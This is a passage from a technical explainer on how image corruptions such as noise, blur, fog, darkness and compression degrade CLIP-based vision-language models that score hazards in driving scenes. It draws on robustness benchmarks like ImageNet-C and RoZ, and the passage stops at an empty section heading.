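# How image corruptions affect CLIP-based vision-language models that interpret driving scenes

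## How CLIP compares images with text, and what image corruptions are

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model converts a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and converts a sentence into a vector of the same length. The two vectors point in similar directions when the sentence fits the picture. To describe a road scene without training a dedicated classifier, researchers on automated driving can therefore compare a camera frame with phrases such as "a pedestrian crossing the road" or "a clear lane ahead" and take the best match. But darkness, fog, vibration, dirt on the lens and heavy compression often degrade frames from a moving car. They alter the pixels, which changes how well the frame matches each phrase.

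### Two encoders and a shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, separate networks whose outputs have the same dimension (512 in the ViT-B/32 version, according to Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation). CLIP scales each output to length 1, and the resulting vector is the embedding of the image or text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product because both have length 1. It is 1 when the embeddings are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

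The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns from mismatched pairs as well as matched ones. Take a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and caption embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The training procedure computes all $N^2$ similarities, multiplies them by a positive number $s$, and minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

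The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image $i$ among all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true image for caption $i$ among all images in the batch. The loss falls as the embeddings of true pairs move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. The loss has no term for danger or physical distance, so the embeddings represent hazards only to the extent that doing so helped match web images with their captions.

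The logit scale, $s$, is learned during training. The software stores its logarithm, which starts at 2.6592, so $s$ starts at about 14.3; Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. OpenAI's usage notes, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, describe the output as cosine similarities times 100, so the cap is in effect the working value. Suppose one phrase has similarity 0.25 with an image and another has 0.23 (invented figures). At $s=100$, the gap of 0.02 becomes a gap of 2 in the exponent, and the model splits its probability 88 to 12 between the phrases. At the starting value of $s$, the split would be 57 to 43. A very small difference in angle can therefore produce a large difference in probability, although the scale never changes which phrase ranks first.

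Picking the first-placed phrase is zero-shot classification, "zero-shot" because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, write it as

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(y)\big),$$

where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the two encoders and $y$ runs over the candidate labels. Users normally wrap a label in a short sentence such as "a photo of a car", and may average over many wordings; for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP's standard set has 80. The formula always returns something. A frame that shows a fallen tree, scored against phrases about pedestrians and clear lanes, still gets one of those phrases. Nor is the method equally good at everything on a road, even with clean images: Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak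 at recognising traffic signs and at judging the distance to the nearest car.

### What remains of a distant pedestrian

OpenAI released CLIP with several image encoders. One in common use, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the whole image. The others in common use are Vision Transformers (ViT), which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into one vector, and then repeatedly update every patch's vector using all the others. In their names, B and L stand for the base and large networks, and the number after the slash is the side length of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and a second version of ViT-L/14 takes 336 by 336.

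Road cameras produce far larger frames than that. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and produces frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall at 35 metres appears $1000\times1.75/35=50$ pixels tall. If the person is 20 pixels wide, the figure covers 1,000 pixels. Shrinking the frame to a height of 224 pixels multiplies both dimensions by 0.311, which reduces the figure to 15.6 by 6.2 pixels, or about 97 pixels in total.

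| Image encoder | Input side (pixels) | Patches in the image | Pedestrian (pixels) | Pedestrian's area, in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 15.6 × 6.2 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 15.6 × 6.2 | 0.38 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 15.6 × 6.2 | 0.49 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 | 336 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 23.3 × 9.3 | 1.11 |

In ViT-B/32, the pedestrian fills less than a tenth of a patch, and the rest is road or background. The pedestrian covers the equivalent of a whole patch only in the 336-pixel version. At 70 metres, the pedestrian covers a quarter of the area in each version. Small figures were already hard to detect before the present generation of networks. *Pedestrian Detection* (2011) evaluated sixteen earlier detectors and called detection at low resolution "disappointing".

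A wide frame does not fit CLIP's square input. By default, Keras' *CLIPImageConverter* crops the image to keep its proportions. On the frame above, that removes 280 pixels from each side, 44% of the width in total, and may cut out a child stepping off the kerb near the edge of the view. The alternative is to squash the whole frame into the square, which Mintlify's *Image Preprocessing* shows as an option for OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. This keeps everyone in view but makes the pedestrian 3.5 pixels wide instead of 6.2. Koddenbrock and colleagues avoid the choice by cropping driving images around single objects, so that each object fills most of the patch grid. Their test therefore measures whether a model can name a car or a person, which is easier than noticing one in a full scene.

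### Two ways of using CLIP in driving

The simplest way to use CLIP on a driving scene is to score the scene directly. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, compares each frame with six hazard phrases, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five harmless ones, then computes a hazard score from the best match in each set. The study uses OpenAI's trained encoders unchanged. A corruption can affect the score only by changing the image embedding, and therefore its dot products with the phrase embeddings, so its effect is comparatively easy to trace.

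CLIP's image encoder can also be part of a generative vision-language model, which takes images and a question and answers in free text. LLaVA, one such open model, passes the patch vectors from CLIP's ViT-L/14 through a small trained layer and feeds them to a language model along with the question. CLIP's text encoder and the cosine similarity are not used. A corruption that disturbs the patch vectors may still disturb the answer, but the language model can compensate for the damage or make it worse, and a measured change in cosine similarity is not enough to tell which will happen. Koddenbrock and colleagues left such models for later work, reasoning that the models' robustness depends heavily on how the prompt is worded and how the output is parsed.

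### Corruption, attack and natural shift

An image corruption is a change to the pixels that nobody chose in order to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast with an adversarial attack into two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its true label $y$, corruption robustness is

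$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the accuracy under the worst small change $\delta$ within a budget $b$, where the attacker tailors $\delta$ to the classifier. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The changes also look different: an attack may be invisible to a person, while severe fog is obvious to anyone.

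Some attacks on CLIP need no calculation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) includes a typographic attack, which prints the name of a wrong class on the picture. This counts as an attack because someone chooses the word to mislead the model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define the probability that $f$ gives the same answer before and after a small change, $P(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))$, which can be computed without the true label. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times still counts as consistent. Much of the work on driving scenes relies on similar measures because labels for "hazard" are scarce.

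In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a distribution shift natural when the test images are unmodified but differ from the training images, for instance in how people collected them, and synthetic when researchers modify existing images. By this definition, a photograph taken in fog belongs to a natural shift, while a clear photograph with computed fog added is a corruption, which is a kind of synthetic shift. The large advantage of computed fog is that the clear and foggy images show the same road and cars, so any difference in the model's output comes from the fog. However, simulated fog may not closely resemble real fog, and robustness to simulated changes need not carry over to real ones.

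### ImageNet-C

The usual way to test models on corrupted images comes from the same 2019 paper. Earlier groups had tried particular blurs or noises, each with its own settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich created a common set, ImageNet-C, with 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet's validation images. Where they could, they also varied the corruption within a severity, so that every image gets its own fog pattern, for example. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not help with others. They supplied four extra types for development, including Gaussian blur and a mud-and-rain "spatter".

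A severity level means little unless the corruption is also named, because some corruptions cause far more errors than others. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, misclassified an average of 56.5% of images across the five levels of the brightness corruption and 92.3% across the five levels of impulse noise (random black and white pixels). The top level may also be too strong to be informative. *SwordBench* (2026), which applies ImageNet-C corruptions to CLIP, leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

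*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapted the scheme to driving video from a camera behind a windscreen, with 12 corruptions at five levels. Richards uses seven corruption families on still frames from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The table compares Richards's ranges with those in YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C code, level 1 to 5 | Richards, level 1 to 5 |
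|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38 | none |
| Gaussian blur | σ from 1 to 6 pixels (extra set) | σ from 1 to 8 pixels |
| Motion blur | kernel of 21 to 41 pixels | kernel of 3 to 25 pixels |
| Fog | layer weight 1.5 to 3 | density 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Low light | none | scale 0.8 to 0.2 |
| JPEG compression | quality 25 to 7 | quality 90 to 10 |
| Occlusion | spatter only (extra set) | 5% to 60% masked |
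| Downsampling | to 0.6 down to 0.25 of the side | to 0.9 down to 0.2 of the side |

### How each corruption works, and what it stands for on a car

With pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise is $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn independently at random for every pixel and "clip" limits values to this range. Shot noise simulates light arriving as single photons. The code draws a Poisson count with mean $cx$ and divides it by $c$, which falls from 60 to 3 as the noise gets stronger. At $c=3$, a mid-grey pixel has an average count of only 1.5, so its value is largely random. Both kinds of noise simulate a sensor that receives too little light. Aher filmed at night with a shutter time of 1/40 second and a sensitivity of ISO 1600, so even the "clean" night clips contain some noise.

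Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted mean of its neighbours, with weights proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ at distance $d$. It is a rough stand-in for a lens out of focus. (True defocus spreads a point into a disc, and ImageNet-C has a separate corruption for that.)

Motion blur occurs when the camera or objects in the scene move during the exposure. With the camera assumed earlier, a cyclist who crosses at 5 metres per second, 10 metres ahead, moves 500 pixels per second across the image. This produces a smear of 12.5 pixels at an exposure of 1/40 second, and half a pixel at 1/1000 second, a plausible daylight setting. The smear differs from object to object, and when the car drives straight ahead it grows towards the edges of the frame. The simplest simulation averages pixels along a line, $x'(p)=\frac1k\sum_i x(p+i\,r)$, for $k$ steps in direction $r$. It applies the same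 blur to the whole frame, including parked cars and the horizon.

The standard optical model of fog turns a clear pixel $x$ into $x'=x\,t+A(1-t)$ with $t=e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the object, $\beta$ the density of the fog and $A$ the brightness of the scattered light. Distant objects therefore fade more than near ones. The ImageNet-C code uses a cruder method that ignores distance. It adds a random cloud pattern $m$ with weight $w$ and rescales the result, giving $x'=(x+wm)/(1+w)$ for an image whose brightest value is 1. This reduces contrast to 40% of the original at level 1 and 25% at level 5 across the whole image, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car fades as much as the skyline, unlike in real fog. Richards gives a density range but no formula, so it is unclear which of the two methods his fog resembles.

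The simplest model of low light multiplies every pixel value by a constant, $x'=ax$ with $a<1$. CLIP's preprocessing does not undo this darkening, because it subtracts the same mean and divides by the same standard deviation for every image. ImageNet-C has no equivalent corruption; its "brightness" corruption only makes images brighter. Multiplication alone is also milder than real night conditions, which bring noise, longer exposures and headlight glare. Aher's low-light corruption does amplify sensor noise as it dims the image.

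JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, which removes fine texture and makes the block edges visible. For driving, JPEG compression is a stand-in for the damage caused by recording images or sending them over a limited connection, though the systems that do this in cars generally use video codecs, whose artifacts differ somewhat.

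Occlusion overwrites part of the frame, $x'=(1-M)x+Mv$, where the mask $M$ is 1 on the covered area and $v$ is the fill colour. It simulates mud, a leaf or water drops on the lens. This corruption does not include a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, because the van is part of the scene and the image itself is intact.

Downsampling shrinks the image and enlarges it again, imitating a low-resolution camera or a low-bandwidth data link. CLIP's own resizing interferes with this test. BDD100K frames are 720 pixels high, and Richards's five evenly spaced levels would reduce them to 648, 522, 396, 270 and 144 rows. A 224-pixel CLIP model shrinks frames to 224 rows anyway, so if the corruption is applied to the full frame, only the last level removes much detail that the model would have used. The same reasoning applies to blur. A σ of 8 pixels on the full frame shrinks to 2.5 at CLIP's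 input, which is milder than level 3 of ImageNet-C, where σ is 3 on an image that is already small. Richards states neither the frame size at which the corruptions are applied nor which CLIP encoder he used, so his severity levels are hard to compare with those of other studies.

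## Robustness to natural variation and robustness to corruption

OpenAI's researchers originally tested CLIP on natural distribution shifts, not synthetic corruptions. Their seven test sets show ImageNet's classes, or closely related ones, in unfamiliar forms. ImageNetV2 contains new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified, and the other two sets consist of video frames. An ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's own validation images. CLIP reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. If an ordinary classifier lost 40 points, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet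 accuracy might lose only 10.

Later tests do not support the idea that training on varied web images makes a model robust in general, and therefore robust to a dirty lens or a noisy night-time sensor.

### Two measures of robustness

Taori and colleagues had found that a classifier's accuracy on a shifted test set rises predictably with its accuracy on ImageNet. A better classifier therefore does better on sketches too, without any special robustness. Effective robustness is the accuracy left over after subtracting this expected part. Let $a_1(m)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on the standard test set and $a_2(m)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Then

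$$\rho(m)=a_2(m)-\beta(a_1(m)),\qquad \beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ come from a straight-line fit to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Relative robustness is just $a_2(m')-a_2(m)$, the difference in shifted accuracy between a changed model $m'$ and the original $m$.

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose the trend predicts 40% accuracy on sketches for any classifier with 60% on ImageNet, and a new model with that ImageNet accuracy reaches 50% on sketches. Its effective robustness is +10 points. If it replaces a model that gets 55% on sketches, its relative robustness is −5 points. Relative robustness matters more for a car, because missing a cyclist is just as dangerous when the trend predicted even more misses.

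### CLIP against matched ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues applied both measures in a benchmark called RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), which has the same seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and eleven adversarial attacks. They tested six of OpenAI's original CLIP models from 2021. Four of these have a "standard" counterpart, a classifier trained on ImageNet with the same type of image encoder.

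On natural shifts, some of the differences are enormous. The standard ResNet-50 gets 76.13% on ImageNet and 35.05% on ImageNet-R. CLIP's ResNet-50 starts lower, at 59.85%, and gets 60.51% on the renditions. (A score above the clean one is less odd than it looks, because ImageNet-R uses only 200 of the 1,000 classes.)

CLIP's advantage varies with the backbone and the test set, though. Averaged over the seven sets, CLIP leads its counterpart by 9.4 points with ResNet-50 and 13.3 with ResNet-101, but only by 1.5 with ViT-B/32 and 3.5 with ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP improves relative robustness on every natural set except ImageNetV2, but in their own figures, CLIP with ViT-B/32 trails on five of the seven sets and leads only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which consist of artwork and drawings. Part of the ResNet-50 advantage also comes from ImageNet-A, where the standard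 model scores 0.81% because the dataset's makers picked images that such a network gets wrong.

On ImageNet-C, CLIP has no such advantage. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13 | 59.85 | 84.20 | 68.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.29 | 19.63 | 54.11 | 39.48 |
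| Shot noise | 27.03 | 18.09 | 52.74 | 37.82 |
| Impulse noise | 23.81 | 12.23 | 52.14 | 35.05 |
| Defocus blur | 38.75 | 26.06 | 54.28 | 42.03 |
| Motion blur | 38.67 | 25.36 | 62.84 | 44.75 |
| Fog | 45.83 | 38.55 | 61.48 | 51.53 |
| Brightness | 68.02 | 50.35 | 78.18 | 62.33 |
| JPEG compression | 53.41 | 32.42 | 69.63 | 50.01 |
| Mean of all 15 | 39.17 | 26.67 | 60.12 | 43.87 |

Across four pairs of models and 15 corruptions, CLIP is less accurate than its counterpart in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception is snow with ViT-B/32. Noise damages CLIP's ResNet-50 most, and the model gets only one image in eight right under impulse noise. The choice of encoder matters about as much as the choice of training. For example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 under all three kinds of noise.

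The comparison favours the standard models because they were trained on ImageNet, and ImageNet-C consists of altered ImageNet photographs. They lead CLIP by 15 to 16 points before any corruption. After corruption they lead by 12.5 points with ResNet-50, 12.0 with ResNet-101, 10.5 with ViT-B/32 and 16.3 with ViT-B/16, so CLIP loses fewer points in three of the four pairs. As a share of clean accuracy, however, CLIP does slightly worse, keeping 45% against 51% with ResNet-50 and 64% against 65% with ViT-B/32. Wang and colleagues call CLIP's effective robustness comparable and its relative robustness much worse. That reading seems fair. Corruption does not hurt CLIP unusually badly, but CLIP does not show the unusual resistance to it that it has to sketches and paintings.

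CLIP's robustness relative to the standard model depends on the corruption, which the averages obscure. In all four pairs, CLIP keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy than the standard model under simulated fog (64% versus 60% for ResNet-50, 75% versus 73% for ViT-B/16), but a clearly smaller share under JPEG compression (54% versus 70% for ResNet-50).

RoZ also includes ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The score measures how often a model's top answer changes during a sequence, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 64.9 and its counterpart 33.2, while CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 113.7 and its counterpart 57.9. CLIP's answers are about twice as unstable, a drawback in a system that interprets video from a moving car. Lower accuracy may explain some of this difference, since a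 model that scores two classes almost equally will switch between them more easily.

### What the training images covered

The kind of images in the training data may explain why the same model copes with cartoons but not with noise. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) argues against the size of the training set as the explanation, because randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Training on captions is not enough either. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models trained on different data and found that those trained on web collections were the most robust to natural shifts, while those trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were not robust.

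CLIP may be robust to natural variation partly because its web training data contained the test images. Wang and colleagues looked for overlap by removing test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, one of the synthetic sets. They take this as a sign that overlap explains part of CLIP's natural robustness. The evidence is thin, because removing images can also make a test harder or easier for unrelated reasons, and on ImageNetV2, unlike the other natural sets, CLIP has no advantage over the standard models for overlap to explain. CLIP's developers had checked 35 datasets themselves and found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the overlap rarely shifted accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

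A stronger test of whether CLIP's robustness comes from training images that closely resemble the test images is to remove those images and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any image in ImageNet's training set does. For ImageNet-Sketch, they removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. The retrained model's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but an ImageNet classifier with similar clean accuracy would be expected to reach only about 14%. Highly similar training images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

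Their procedure left many other drawings in the training data, and a sketch of a cat may help a model recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. They found that at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION set, or some 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A CLIP model trained only on 57 million photographs did much worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on web data that included them, so most of the apparent generalisation to a new style came from having seen that style in training.

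There is also a problem with the measure. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that effective robustness depends on which test set counts as "standard". When they used ImageNet, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC, the ranking reversed. A model does worse on a reference set that it did not train on, so the trend line expects less of it, and its shifted accuracy looks like a bonus. Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once,

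$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

With this correction, the average effective robustness of their LAION-trained models fell from 5.96 points to zero. Larger OpenCLIP models that they downloaded kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R, where it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. The correction requires knowing the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues also note that the linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy can fail for some corruptions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on effective robustness for ImageNet-C.

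CLIP models are also more robust to some kinds of natural variation than to others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) sorts ImageNet photographs by what is unusual about them. CLIP models handled unusual sizes, colours, shapes and textures better than other models with the same overall accuracy, but were worse with unusual poses and objects only partly in view. Both weaknesses matter on a road, where a cyclist may be bending down or half out of the frame. An earlier version of this work, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), found that the pattern depends on the training dataset and that no dataset is best on every factor.

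### Why corruption is different

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacked such images. A result from CLIP's developers fits this idea. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, which is worse than simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. When the developers searched the training data, they found almost no images that looked like those digits.

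But missing training images cannot fully explain the ImageNet-C results. ImageNet has no artificially noisy photographs either, and the standard models still score higher. The web presumably contains many badly compressed pictures, yet CLIP keeps a much smaller share of its accuracy under JPEG compression than its counterparts do.

In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) examined the embeddings of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION's two-billion-image collection. The model's accuracy is 66.97% on ImageNet and 74.36% on ImageNet-R, but it averages 23.06% on ImageNet-C, where they tested only severity 5. Accuracy there is 54.75% under the brightness corruption, 34.39% in fog, 19.13% under motion blur and 6.02% under Gaussian noise.

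They then measured how tightly the image embeddings cluster, using the average of $e^{-\|z_1-z_2\|^2}$ over pairs of images. A value of 1 would mean that all images have the same embedding. The value is 0.513 on clean ImageNet, 0.500 on ImageNet-R and 0.855 under Gaussian noise. If every pair were equally far apart, the clean and noisy values would correspond to cosine similarities of 0.67 and 0.92. Paintings of a dog and a bus therefore still have distant embeddings, but noise brings the embeddings of a dog photograph and a bus photograph close together, leaving much less difference to use when matching each image to a phrase. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found the same kind of collapse both within and between classes, and found that it grows with severity.

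Adachi and colleagues explain the collapse with information theory. The embedding is computed from the corrupted image, so it cannot hold more information about the original scene than the corrupted pixels do. This limit applies to every encoder, so it does not explain why one encoder recognises 54% of a set of noisy images and another 39%. At moderate severities the pixels still contain the information, but the weaker encoder fails to extract it.

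Better prompt wording does little to improve accuracy. In Adachi and colleagues' tests, averaging over 80 prompts raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 23.06% to 23.97%, and adding the name of the corruption to the prompt lowered it to 22.70%. Prompts learned automatically from ImageNet raised or lowered Wang and colleagues' average by less than one point. The OpenCLIP model identified the correct corruption out of 15 in 23.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

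### Newer encoders

Most of these results concern models trained between 2021 and 2023. The best recent comparison is in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image encoder trained without captions and tests it against the strongest public alternatives. These include PEcore, another recent encoder trained with text, and SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP, which scores each image-text pair separately. The test freezes each encoder and trains a linear classifier on top of it using ImageNet. This gives every model the same exposure to ImageNet, which removes the largest unfairness in RoZ.

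| Encoder | Trained with text | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | yes | 87.9 | 85.2 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1 | 92.2 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | yes | 89.3 | 92.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3 | 81.1 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4 | 91.1 | 19.6 |

SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 11 points on renditions but has a clearly higher error on corruptions, so a current model can still be better at one kind of robustness and worse at the other. PEcore equals SigLIP 2 on renditions and comes close to the best on corruptions, so an encoder trained with text can also be robust to corruption. The encoders differ in size, data and training recipe, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. It also gives no ImageNet-C results for models trained on labelled images, and it does not test the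 encoders with zero-shot phrases, which a hazard score would use.

Koddenbrock and colleagues compared CLIP's zero-shot performance with that of the original SigLIP and ALIGN, an older Google model, in six domains, from medical diagnosis to driving. CLIP had the lowest mean corruption error in every domain. SigLIP did better in medicine and manufacturing on a measure that counts only the errors added by corruption. ALIGN often had high accuracy on clean images but deteriorated sharply under mild noise. In the people-recognition test, the encoder that scored highest on clean images was the most fragile.

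Another recent idea is to filter the training data. *Interpreting CLIP* includes models trained on DataComp, a filtered web collection, and places them among the most robust. However, it tests only natural shifts, so it doesn't show whether filtering helps with noise or blur. In *SwordBench*, from May 2026, Gaussian noise and shot noise were the only corruptions that did consistent damage across the image encoders tested. CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise.

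### Robust to whatever captions leave out

The Oxford researcher Yarin Gal gave a different reason for caution in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021), one that applies even to clear images. People caption a photograph "my dog" wherever the dog is in the frame. The training loss pulls the embeddings of all such photographs towards the same caption embedding, and so towards one another, which makes the model insensitive to the dog's position. Gal calls this a soft invariance, meaning that it comes from the data and is not built into the network. He attributes CLIP's robustness to this kind of invariance. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a banana have similar captions, so they get similar embeddings.

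The same mechanism can erase details that a driver needs. Gal imagines many dashcam pictures with the caption "a black car in front of me". Some also show a pedestrian about to cross, and some show a red light where others show a green one. If the captions never mention these details, the loss is lower when the model maps all the pictures to the same embedding. Being robust to a detail then means ignoring it, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Gal reports that his group tried to classify red and green traffic lights with CLIP and got "very bad performance", but he gives no figures.

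Gal notes that real captions vary and some do mention the pedestrian, so the embedding will be a compromise between many captions rather than omit the pedestrian entirely. The contrastive loss also adds some pressure to retain such details, since it rewards the model for telling apart two similar street scenes with different captions in the same batch. Gal presents the idea as an informal theory that could yield testable predictions. It is a persuasive explanation of why success on ImageNet, where each picture has one main object, may not carry over to a frame in which the important object is small and nobody would have mentioned it in a caption.

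### Real fog and simulated fog

People photograph fog and mention it in captions, so CLIP's training data probably includes many foggy streets. If coverage drives natural robustness, these images should help CLIP with real fog, and they may be why it holds up relatively well under ImageNet-C's fog. On Gal's account, however, a caption such as "a foggy morning" also teaches the model to represent the fog, and such a caption is unlikely to mention a faint pedestrian.

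The published results settle neither point. None of the seven natural test sets isolates weather, so the 75% figure contains almost no information about fog. ImageNet-C tests fog separately, but its artificial haze doesn't thicken with distance, and its photographs mostly show one large object. The fall from 68% to 52% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 therefore measures how much worse it gets at naming an object washed out by haze. A model could do well on that test and still miss a person 60 metres away in real fog. It could also do badly on the test but see that person, if the artificial cloud pattern disturbs the encoder in a way that real fog does not.

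Real fog is also harder to test with because a foggy photograph usually has no clear photograph of the same scene to compare it with. To find out whether the model missed something, a person or another sensor must record what was on the road.

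## How image-text similarity becomes a hazard score

Zero-shot classification returns the best-matching phrase from a list, but a system that screens a road for danger needs a yes or no, or at least a number that rises with the danger. The hazard score is meant to supply that number. A drop in the score under blur or darkness matters only to the extent that the score tracks hazards, which is uncertain even in clean images.

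### Eleven phrases and one number

Richards defines the hazard score of an image $x$ as

$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{h\in H}\,u(x)\cdot v(h)\;-\;\max_{n\in N}\,u(x)\cdot v(n),$$

where $u(x)$ is the image embedding, $v$ gives the embedding of a phrase, $H$ is the set of hazard phrases and $N$ the set of non-hazard phrases. A positive score counts as "hazard" and a negative one as "no hazard". The table lists all eleven phrases. The similarities are invented, for a frame in which a cyclist rides ahead of the car on a city street.

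| Hazard phrase | Similarity (invented) | Non-hazard phrase | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian crossing the road | 0.241 | a clear road with no obstacles | 0.231 |
| a cyclist in the lane | 0.252 | a normal highway scene | 0.226 |
| a stopped vehicle blocking traffic | 0.236 | an empty intersection | 0.238 |
| road debris on the street | 0.219 | a clear lane ahead | 0.233 |
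| a construction zone on the road | 0.228 | a normal driving scene | 0.246 |
| an emergency vehicle with flashing lights | 0.224 | | |

The score is 0.252 − 0.246 = +0.006, so the verdict is "hazard". The other nine similarities do not affect the score. If a darker copy of the frame matches "a cyclist in the lane" at only 0.244 and the other ten values stay the same, the score becomes −0.002 and the verdict flips. Adding a phrase could also flip the verdict without any change to the image. If the harmless set also contained "a busy city street", with a similarity of 0.255, the original frame would score −0.003.

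Some of the harmless phrases describe a type of place as well as its safety. An image of a motorway with a stalled lorry still closely resembles "a normal highway scene" because it shows a motorway, and this lowers the hazard score despite the lorry.

Richards has no hazard labels to check the score against. He reports that open roads score low and that dense traffic, nearby road users and obstructions score high, and he shows the four lowest- and four highest-scoring images. This is some evidence that the score is sensible, but a score that measured only how busy a street is would pass the same check.

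### A test with labelled hazards

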